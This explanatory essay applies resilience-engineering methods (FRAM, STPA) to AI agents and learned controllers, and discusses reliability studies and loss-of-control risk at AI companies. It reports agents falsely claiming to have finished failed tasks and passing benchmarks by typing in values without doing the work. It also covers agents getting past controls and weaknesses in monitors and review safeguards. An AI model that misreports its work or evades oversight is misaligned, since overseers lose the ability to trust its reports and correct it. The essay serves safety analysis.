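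DeepMind's engineers also kept the controller within a narrower operating range than they could have allowed, accepting smaller savings for safety. This is the kind of trade-off Hollnagel had in mind for machines, because people made it in advance. But the controller also predicted the effects of its actions before taking them, though only for one quantity in one kind of building. That fits less well with Hollnagel's claim, in his 2023 slides, that "machines are reactive, but humans are proactive".

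### An agent whose supplier updates the model

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out the steps of a task, such as searching the web, editing a file or changing a booking. It is much harder to describe than a cooling controller.

Engineers know how they train a language model and what arithmetic it performs, but they know far less about why the arithmetic produces a particular answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its attempt to find out in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Its method captured only a fraction of the computation even for short, simple prompts, and researchers needed a few hours to understand what it captured from a prompt of a few dozen words.

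Customers know even less. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, pointed out that people who use the leading models through the suppliers' standard interfaces cannot inspect the models' internal states. They usually have to estimate an agent's confidence in an answer by asking it.

A useful description of an agent also needs many details. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with 12 measures of reliability, and the results depended on the kind of work. The models did tasks from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, and answered GAIA's 165 questions, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. Rewording the instructions made little difference to most leading models on the airline tasks but caused pronounced drops for several models on GAIA. A description that is accurate for airline tasks may therefore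 be wrong for web research.

How long an adequate description takes depends on what it has to cover. Running all 165 GAIA questions five times makes 825 runs, which would take less than six days one after another at the study's limit of ten minutes a question. A laboratory can run many at once. Designing the tests and judging the results takes longer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026. If the 11 weeks ended when METR published its report on 5 November, at least one of those models finished during the investigation. METR was studying a company's work rather than a single model, so the 11 weeks are only a rough guide to how long a thorough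 evaluation takes.

The tests can also run out of tasks hard enough to measure the strongest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary account of METR's work, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people 16 hours or more, which left little to measure those models with. METR has since added longer tasks, but its account of the new tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still reports that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

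The choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR (2026) changed its task suite and testing software in January, its estimate of the length of task GPT-5 could handle rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed.

Models do change often, though, and Hollnagel thought this condition the most important. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 4.7 on 16 April. A customer who always used the newest version would have switched twice in 143 days, or about once every ten weeks. By the time an 11-week evaluation was finished, that customer would probably be using a newer model than the one evaluated. Rabanser and colleagues warned that each update can change an agent's reliability in ways its accuracy doesn't reveal.

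A customer can avoid this by staying with an old version for as long as the supplier offers it. Even a slow evaluation would then stay accurate about the model. But websites, databases and the customer's own software would keep changing, and even a small change to the prompt can alter what an agent does.

So learning alone doesn't make a controller intractable. The cooling system is fairly tractable, while a general agent with a frequently updated model falls short on all four conditions, at least for the customer. The supplier knows more about the model and decides when it changes, but usually knows less about the work the customer gives it.

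### How much do repeated runs differ?

The simplest test of "near constant performance" is to give an agent the same task several times. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) did this with agents that operate ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. It was therefore inconsistent on more than half of the tasks it could do.

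An average score can hide how much an agent's performance varies. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a coding agent built on GLM-5.1, a mid-range model. The agent's overall quality score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.9. But of the 32 test cases, it passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and passed the other 16 only sometimes.

These agents can fail at a task and then complete it on the next attempt without any repair, unlike the machine Hollnagel describes, which works until it breaks.

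Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness, since a language model usually picks each next word partly by chance. Rabanser and colleagues turned this randomness off wherever they could, but outcomes still differed. They suggested causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the supplier's computers. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also made the calculations independent of server load. This raised the share of tasks completed in all three runs for two smaller models, from 12.5% to 18% in one case, but lowered it for a third model, from 22% to 17%.

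Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, the share that the GPT-5 agent completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. In this respect the agent resembles people doing underspecified work. But the researchers used the grading scripts to rewrite the tasks, so part of the gain came from telling the agent what the scripts checked.

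Other variation looks less like human adjustment. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to what appeared on the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. People adjust when something relevant changes, but here either nothing had changed or only cosmetic details had. This variation is more like the effects of fatigue or noise in Hollnagel's list, and has no obvious benefit to the work.

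### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR measures agents by the length of task they can handle. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts an agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times out of five. Metavert took these values from METR's data in October 2026, and the last column is calculated from them:

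| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 at 50% runs from about 5 to 61 hours, so its high ratio may mean little.

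METR gets its 50% and 80% time horizons from one curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon depends only on how steeply the curve falls. A ratio of 6 means that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by about 40%. According to Metavert, METR has found similar trends for both horizons, so agents can do longer tasks than before, but the ratio isn't shrinking.

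This gap does not measure how much an agent varies, although people often cite it as evidence of unreliability. An agent that succeeds on half of all 12-hour tasks might always complete one half and always fail the other, or it might have an even chance on every task. The curve would look the same in both cases, and only repeated runs of the same task can distinguish them.

### Where agents save effort

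Some suppliers offer an effort setting that lets customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers. A customer who picks a low setting gives up some thoroughness to save time and money. This trade-off is the closest to Hollnagel's description of machines, and the customer makes it, not the model. More reasoning doesn't improve every aspect of performance. Rabanser and colleagues found that reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but not significantly more consistent on the airline tasks.

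Within a given setting, nobody writes a rule for how many steps the agent should take. On the harder GAIA questions, the Gemini models and many of the Claude models took far more actions than on the easy ones. This resembles a person slowing down for a difficult case, and it is hardly "algorithmic" in Hollnagel's sense. But the computing resources that agents used also differed widely between runs of the same question. A nurse may take longer over the same job on some days because the ward is busier or the nurse is tired, but the agent had no such workload or fatigue to account for the difference.

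Agents also leave out steps. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Cao, Driouich and Thomas in which agents reached the right final state but broke the required procedure in 27% to 78% of their reported successes. These agents closely resemble Heinrich's worker at the circular saw, who cut boards properly without using the push stick. In both cases, inspecting only the finished work would reveal nothing wrong. The reason for the omission is less clear for agents, because breaking a procedure doesn't always save effort.

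Sediqin and colleagues also found that agents claimed to have finished tasks they had failed. They tested five agents on 108 tasks from a benchmark of professional work, and all five did this. They stressed that such a claim is false but may not be a deliberate lie. Like the rule "it has been checked earlier by someone else", a false report is dangerous because the next person in line may skip a check because of it.

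Some agents get a passing score without doing the task. Sediqin and colleagues traced the values in each passing answer through the record of the run to see whether the agent had calculated them, read them somewhere or simply typed them in. Every agent had some passes with no traceable calculation behind them, though the rate varied tenfold between agents. Only 19 of the 84 passes met all of the study's checks. Some of the other 65 failed only because a repeated run gave a different result or because the researchers could not rerun the grading, so not all 65 were cases of cheating.

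Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported that METR estimated the model's 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

This is different from the efficiency–thoroughness trade-off. The saw worker took a risk but still cut the board, whereas an agent that enters a plausible number without calculating it has not done the work, even if the number is right. The nearest human equivalent is gaming a target, as when a clinic meets a waiting-time limit by changing when the clock starts. One could call that efficiency under Hollnagel's principle, but the principle would then cover almost anything that takes less effort than honest work. A manager may get a hurried nurse to restore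 a skipped check by allowing more time, but more time won't help with an agent that training has rewarded for passing the test by any route.

### Copies of one model

People who do the same job differ. One nurse is quick, another is cautious, and they usually have their bad days at different times. An organisation that runs a hundred copies of one model has much less of this variety.

The GPT-5 agent that operates desktop software tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks each time it ran. It succeeded in 57.6% of single runs. If every task had been equally hard and the runs independent, it would have completed about 19% of the tasks in all three runs (0.576³), but it completed 45%.

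This matters when one copy checks another. In an invented example, an agent fails 10% of the time, and a second copy repeats its work to catch mistakes:

- If every task carries the same 10% risk, both copies fail 1% of the time.
- If the agent fails half the time on one task in five and never on the others, both fail 5% of the time.
- If it always fails on the same tenth of tasks, both fail 10% of the time, and the second copy is useless.

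In the middle case, the correlation between the copies' failures is about 0.44. This is close to the highest correlation in the earlier urgent-drug example, where that correlation made harm far more likely.

Buying models from several suppliers may help less than it seems. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between each pair of models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the answers may have been in their training data. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different suppliers pick identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

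But some agreement is inevitable, because hard questions are hard for everyone, including people. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argued that whether models agree too much depends on how someone defines independence and which models and questions they include. To show that copies of a model vary together more than people do, researchers would have to give both groups the same work several times.

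The strongest reason to expect a difference is that every controller that uses a model can change on the same day, when the supplier replaces the model. Nurses pick up new habits at different times, and their colleagues can notice.

### Knowing when to be careful

Hollnagel explained that approximate adjustments seldom do harm because people mostly know what to expect and can compensate, so their approximations are usually nearly right. An agent may have read more about nursing than any nurse and still not know what to expect on a particular ward, for example that its analyser runs slow on Mondays.

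Some evidence suggests that models are weaker at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But designing research is very different from everyday work on a ward.

A finding by Rabanser and colleagues is more relevant. They asked agents after each task how confident they were that they had done it correctly. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence was closer to how often they succeeded. But on GAIA they were no better than older models, and in some cases worse, at distinguishing the tasks they had got right from those they had got wrong. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but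 its reports don't show which tasks someone should check.

People's shortcuts depend on recognising unusual cases. An experienced nurse can hurry through routine infusions because she will probably notice the patient who looks wrong and slow down. An agent that can't recognise an unusual case may save effort when it needs to take more care. On the airline tasks, newer models did get better at recognising their failures, perhaps because those tasks have a narrower range of actions and a simulated customer who responds. This is another reason to expect fewer surprises from a controller with a single, well-defined job.

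### Testing a controller more often than a person

A defender of learned controllers could say that their variability matters less because anyone can measure it. Suppose a hospital wants evidence that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 uses. If it failed once in 1,000 uses, and the runs were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of 3,000 runs without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). At five minutes a run, a hundred computers could finish the test in two and a half hours. A nurse who gave ten infusions a shift would need 300 shifts to give 3,000, and her habits would probably change in that time.

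Because copies of a learned controller are similar, the results of testing one copy apply to every copy of the same version in the same setting. Testers would learn little about a nurse's colleagues by testing her. Testers can also repeat a dangerous situation in simulation as often as they like, which they could not ethically do with a nurse and a real patient.

This argument is strong for the frozen cooling controller, whose tests can closely resemble its work, but weaker for a general agent. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data to argue that the length of real research tasks the company's models could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Real work was messier than the tests. A customer would also have to repeat the 3,000 runs after each update, and would need a way to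 tell whether the agent had done the task or only satisfied the grader.

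## What has functional resonance analysis found in systems that contain AI?

Tests of an AI agent alone can't show how the people and checks around it will change once it is in daily use. Hollnagel designed FRAM for that kind of question. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026), a workshop paper, applied it to a company that develops AI models and lets its own engineers use one of them as a coding agent.

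### A coding agent at an AI company

The team wanted to know how such a company could lose control of its agent. They considered control lost when people could no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the agent's changes to the company's code and systems in time to prevent serious harm.

They modelled a generic company, using public documents such as the safety frameworks and risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked what could still go wrong if the company already had the kinds of safeguards these documents describe: automated monitoring of agents, human review of code, restrictions on what agents can run, and ways for staff to report concerns.

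They did not try to calculate the probability of a catastrophic loss of control, because none has ever happened and there is no record to estimate from. They also did not use fault trees, because people could lose control gradually without any part failing first.

Alongside FRAM they used STPA and a related method, STECA, which is used to find gaps in a written plan for running a system. With STECA they found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the public documents. For example, the documents name someone who can allow wider use of a model before a full audit, but nobody who can cut its use back. The team acknowledged that companies may have such a person without saying so. With STPA they found that a command to stop the agent could arrive too late, for example because of a slow approval process or a delayed warning. They then used FRAM to ask whether safeguards that all worked as designed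 could still weaken through ordinary use.

### Six functions

The FRAM model has six functions. This table condenses the team's descriptions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | How it normally varies |
|---|---|---|
| **Develop software with the agent** | A developer | Instructions may be precise or vague, and approvals careful or automatic |
| **Write and run code changes** | The agent | Code may be sound or subtly wrong, and its explanation accurate or misleading |
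| **Add changes to the shared code** | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Human review may be careful or cursory |
| **Monitor the agent** | Monitoring models and human analysts | Risk scores may be wrong or late |
| **Provide computers and networks** | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
| **Set policies and permissions** | Leaders, safety and security staff | Treated as stable over a single task |

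Most of the analysis concerns the point where a reviewer decides whether to accept a change. The reviewer has the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and, in principle, a risk score from the monitor. But the monitor examines a session only after it has ended. OpenAI reported a delay of 30 minutes, so a reviewer who accepts a change after ten minutes does so without the score. The score can then only help the company undo any damage.

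The policies affect all four working functions at once. They specify how the developer should write code, limit what the agent may do, set the standard for reviewers and determine when the monitor raises an alert.

### Correlated drift

Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns from this model. In one, which they call correlated control drift, every safeguard gradually weakens through steps that each seem reasonable. Staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent produces more code, but the number of reviewers doesn't increase. These changes all reduce protection because they respond to the same pressures: people want to work faster, are tired of false alarms, and have come to trust the agent.

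The safeguards let through many more dangerous changes when they all weaken together than when only one does. Suppose four independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous changes, so that one in 10,000 gets past all four. If one check weakens until it catches only 70%, three in 10,000 will get through. If all four weaken that much, 81 in 10,000 will, though someone responsible for a single check would see only a modest decline.

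As with the staff shortage in the urgent-drug example, the danger comes from a common cause.

The FRAM model shows what the policies affect, but not what makes them change. The team listed only the outputs of the policy function, and brought it into the foreground when they discussed drift. Their text describes pressures for speed and fewer alarms, but no lines in the diagram represent them. The diagram therefore shows why a change in policy would spread so widely. The claim that policies will drift depends on the team's general knowledge of organisations.

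### A new model overnight

Drift takes months, but a company can replace its model in a day. The staff may have set the monitor's alerts, the reviewers' rules and the agent's permissions to suit the old model. If the new model is more capable or makes different mistakes, these safeguards no longer fit it, even though nobody has changed them. The team thought this could happen if the company let its engineers use a model before finishing its tests or updating the monitors.

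How long the mismatch lasts depends on how quickly staff can adjust the safeguards. If a company switched models every ten weeks and took two weeks to adjust, its safeguards would be out of date for a fifth of the time. A company could avoid this by finishing the adjustments before each switch, but it would have to wait two weeks longer for a better model.

### A codebase in the agent's image

An agent reads existing code before it writes more, including its own earlier work that a reviewer accepted. It may also write tests and documentation, so any consistent bias it has can end up in the tests that are supposed to detect it. A test that expects the wrong answer will pass faulty code and reject correct code.

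The share of agent-written code can grow quickly. If a company replaces a random 5% of its code each month and an agent writes 80% of the new code, the agent will have written about 37% of the total after one year and 57% after two.

This pattern, which the team calls codebase saturation, is a feedback loop, so it comes closer than drift to what Hollnagel meant by a dynamic effect. The danger of having an agent write a large share of the code depends on whether its mistakes are consistent and whether anything independent of the agent would reveal them. The large share isn't dangerous in itself, since a good agent could write better tests than the ones it replaced.

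### Reviewers who read the explanation first

The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. A reviewer who reads the explanation before or alongside the code may look for signs that the code does what the agent intended, without asking whether it should do that. Carlucci and colleagues stressed that the explanation can anchor even a careful reviewer.

The same kind of influence impairs nurses' double-checks. A company could measure the effect on code review by planting faults in a sample of changes and withholding the explanations from half of the reviewers. It would also have to measure review time, because a good explanation can help a reviewer find a fault sooner.

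### What did FRAM add?

The team said that all three methods produced findings that tests of the model alone would have missed. That seems right, because testing a coding agent won't reveal that its owner granted it 40 exceptions and forgot to withdraw them.

The team may not have needed FRAM to find these problems. Its STPA results already included people trusting a system too much because of its past performance, and people growing used to warning signs that had proved harmless. They also included the hazard that an AI system could influence the tests used to evaluate it, which is the danger in codebase saturation. FRAM helped connect such problems to particular steps in the work, but only a comparison with a team that did not use FRAM could show how much this added.

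The team also used a language model to help identify couplings and suggest patterns. They warned that its use could affect which patterns they considered, and described the results as candidates. They discarded at least two patterns, one because their assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

### Four limits

FRAM is a method for studying work-as-done, but the team had only public documents, which describe work-as-imagined. An employee may know that reviewers open the risk score first, or that nobody looks at it, but a safety framework would not include either fact.

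The study also does not show that any of the four patterns occurs. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledged this and declined to rank the patterns by likelihood or severity because they had no operational data. They added that other analysts could reasonably have built a different model from the same sources.

They had to override one of FRAM's default assumptions, that technology varies little. In their view, the agent's output varies as much as a person's, but the agent works at machine speed and lacks the social accountability and awareness of its situation that restrain people. They suggested that FRAM may need a new category for functions that are neither human nor technological in the usual sense. They could still use FRAM, but it gave them no default assumption about how an agent varies.

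The last limit is harder to fix. FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. This limit is important because AI agents got past controls in security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026. STPA covers some of the gap, since the team's list of scenarios includes an agent that finds another way to proceed when a restriction blocks it. An analyst can consider that scenario without deciding what the agent intended.

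### Overtaking on a rural road

Other researchers have used FRAM with much better access to the work. Grabbe, Gales and colleagues (2021), in *Functional Resonance Analysis in an Overtaking Situation in Road Traffic*, compared a human driver with an automated car that did not need a person ready to take over. In the scenario, a car follows a slower one at 80 km/h on a straight road with a 100 km/h limit, and the task is to overtake it. There is another car behind, and more are coming the other way.

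The model started from a published analysis of driving tasks. Ten people then drove in a simulator, taking the role of each of the four drivers in turn. The researchers stopped the simulator at five points to ask participants what they would do next. Seven human factors experts reviewed the resulting model over several meetings. A second simulator study, with 30 drivers, helped show how people's driving varied.

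A calculation, which is not from the study, shows why the other drivers matter. Suppose the overtaking car travels at 100 km/h, the car in front travels at 80 km/h, and the overtaking car has to gain 60 metres on it. This takes 10.8 seconds, and the overtaking car covers 300 metres in that time. An oncoming car at 100 km/h also covers 300 metres, so the overtaking driver needs about 600 metres of clear road. If the driver in front speeds up to 90 km/h, which is still below the limit, overtaking takes twice as long and needs twice as much clear road, about 1,200 metres.

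Grabbe and colleagues concluded that designers should aim for automation that adapts to the driver and works with them, instead of full automation. Their comparison was uneven because they could watch people drive but relied on interviews with automation experts for the automated car. They studied a possible design, not a particular learned controller, so the study can't show how much a real one would vary. Their 30 drivers were German students and research staff aged 21 to 30.

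In slides for a meeting of FRAM users, Grabbe (2023) described FRAM models as only partly falsifiable, because it is difficult to test empirically how their functions interact. He wrote that a FRAM model "can rather be calibrated than validated". The same difficulty applies to the coding-agent study, and Carlucci and colleagues could not calibrate their model either, because they had no observations to compare it with.

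FRAM may be easier to justify as a design aid. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes a case study of a planned autonomous vehicle service. While drawing the model, the service's designers noticed that their specification lacked several important functions, and added them. But their version of FRAM connected functions only by inputs and outputs, much like a flow chart, so a simpler method might have revealed the same omissions.

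*Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* describes a FRAM model of how hospital staff treat wounds after surgery. The researchers based the model on 28 observations and used it to work out what a robotic assistant would have to handle. They chose FRAM because engineers often design from textbooks and policies, while staff adapt their work to each patient. A robot built only for the textbook procedure could leave staff to deal with every exception.

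### Two warnings from practitioners

Software engineers who follow resilience engineering have made predictions about AI agents, so far based more on argument than data. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, an August blog post by Hochstein (2026), responds to Boris Tane's proposal that agents deal with software failures first and call a person only when they can't solve the problem. Tane has founded a company based on this idea.

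Hochstein expected this to work in many cases, but he worried about failures too complex for the agents, in which their attempted repairs make the system worse before anyone calls for help. The engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and the effects of those repairs, perhaps while the agents were still making changes. He thought more capable models could make this harder, because their behaviour would become more complex without becoming more human.

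Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent will know when to stop. The tests described earlier give Hochstein some support, since newer models were no better than older ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on difficult research questions. But those tests did not involve software failures, and Hochstein did not estimate how often his scenario would occur. Engineers also sometimes make failures worse, so a fair comparison would count the harm done by both engineers and agents.

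In November, *Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) described a slower process, drawn from David Woods and Sidney Dekker's research on what happens when organisations introduce complex technology whose workings users can't see. The technology can do something new, so managers expect more. It also brings new difficulties, which workers find ways around. Because the workarounds succeed, managers don't see the difficulties, and they blame the worker when something finally goes wrong.

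Allspaw constructed three scenarios to see how this might happen with generative AI. In the first, developers learn that an agent tends to mishandle errors or invent software packages, and they make private rules for checking its work. The amount of code grows, so they review each change less thoroughly. Eventually they miss a security flaw, and someone says they should have caught it. In the second, an engineer relies on an agent's incomplete summary of an outage. In the third, staff stop carefully editing customer messages drafted by a model.

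The scenarios are plausible, and the one about messages resembles the saw worker's habit, but Allspaw made clear that they are invented. He also said that people who have seen the pattern will recognise it in unexpected places. That may mean the pattern is common, or that it is easy to fit to any story.

Allspaw expects reviews to become shallower as agents write more code, and so does Carlucci's team. Their agreement adds little evidence, because they draw on the same school of thought. A company could test the prediction by recording how long reviewers spend on each change and how many planted faults they find as the volume grows.

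### Keeping people able to respond

The studies and warnings suggest several practical measures, which fit under Hollnagel's four abilities: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. Organisations have tried some of these measures, but others are still proposals.

To respond, someone needs the authority to restrict an agent and a means of stopping it that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Hochstein's scenario also suggests limiting how many repairs an agent may attempt before it must stop and call a person. A limit of two attempts would sometimes wake an engineer for a problem the agent would have solved on the third, but it would leave the engineer fewer changes to untangle.

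The engineer must still know what to do. Suppose a team of five used to handle 100 failures a year, or 20 each, and agents now solve 95 of them. Each engineer will handle one a year, and it will probably be among the hardest. The team could keep in practice by handling some routine failures without the agents, or by rehearsing difficult ones.

A person with a good AI system doesn't always do better than a person alone. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) cites a Danish trial of a system that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. The system recognised cardiac arrests better than the operators did, but operators who received its alerts did not improve significantly. Sujan and colleagues suggested that too many false alarms might have made the operators distrust the system, or that the operators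 were already so good that they had little room to improve. The two explanations would need different remedies, and the trial did not investigate which was right.

AI developers already have staff who respond to alerts about agents. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or six or seven a day. This count shows that people were responding, but it doesn't measure how well they would handle a serious case.

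### Monitoring the checks as well as the agent

Developers also monitor their agents. OpenAI reported that its monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic. But a company can watch nearly everything its agent does and still not notice that its own safeguards are weakening. To detect drift, Carlucci and colleagues recommended tracking measures such as:

- how long it takes someone to act on an alert
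- how much agent-written code there is for each reviewer
- how good a sample of the reviews is
- how many exceptions to the rules exist, and how old they are

They proposed that companies publish summaries and show the full figures only to an auditor, because details of monitoring gaps could help an attacker. They noted that current AI regulation does not generally require such figures.

Hospitals have tried continuous monitoring on at least one learned system. *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems* describes COMPOSER, a model that warns nurses when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team that introduced it tracked the quality of its data and predictions, and planned to retrain it if its performance fell below set limits. Over five months, nurses dismissed only 5.9% of its alerts. This low rate may mean the alerts were good or that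 nurses accepted them too readily, so a hospital would also want to know how often nurses dismissed false alerts.

FRAM can help managers decide what to watch. *A new approach to identifying safety measures across transfers of care* describes a study that used it to look for early warning signs in how a hospital manages insulin for patients who arrive as emergencies. The study did not involve AI, but a software company could use the same approach to find which steps depend most on a reviewer having enough time.

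Monitoring is more useful if the checks have different weaknesses. Carlucci and colleagues pointed out that a monitor built on a language model may share the blind spots of the agent it monitors, and even a monitor from another supplier may share some of them. People and fixed automated tests are likely to fail in other ways, if the agent did not write the tests. Reviewers could also write down what a change should do before they read the agent's explanation.

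Anthropic combines human reviewers, an AI reviewer and automated security tests. It could measure how much these checks differ by planting faults and recording which checks catch each one.

### Anticipating the next model

The pattern of sudden change implies that a company should treat a new model as a change to the whole system. Before switching, staff could run the new model on old tasks, check whether the monitor still catches its mistakes, and update the permissions and review rules. The team's STPA requirements include a stricter rule that if a model becomes too capable for its safeguards, the company must improve them or restrict the model to what they can cover. Leveson favours this kind of constraint.

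None of the studies described here tested this way of managing updates, but researchers have tried the more general step of analysing hazards before using a learned system. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four clinical hazards for assessing the AI Clinician, a system that learned to recommend treatment for sepsis. A hospital that replaced the system could test the new version against the same four hazards and check whether the change had created any new ones.

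The main obstacle is the speed of AI development. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Participants saw value in STPA and in an older method that lists how parts can fail, but thought both would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. These were first impressions rather than reports of experience with the methods, and AI development has not slowed since. A full analysis for every update may be unrealistic, but staff could keep one model of the work and recheck only the functions that each update affects.

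### Learning from ordinary work

Companies mostly learn from incidents, and California law now requires AI developers to report serious ones. But the investigations that follow may not be reliable. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch the behaviour of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend.

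Incident reports would also miss most of what Allspaw described, because when his developers' private rules work, there is no incident to report. One such rule is never to let the agent change the code that controls logins. If a developer leaves, the company may lose that developer's rules. It could collect such rules, test whether they still apply to the current model, and turn the best ones into permissions that the agent can't exceed.

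The wound-care study shows that researchers can observe ordinary work in enough detail to guide a design, though it took place before any robot arrived. Researchers could do the same inside an AI company by watching reviewers accept and reject an agent's changes over several months, including at least one switch to a different model. The coding-agent study relied on public documents, and direct observation could show whether any of its four patterns is real.
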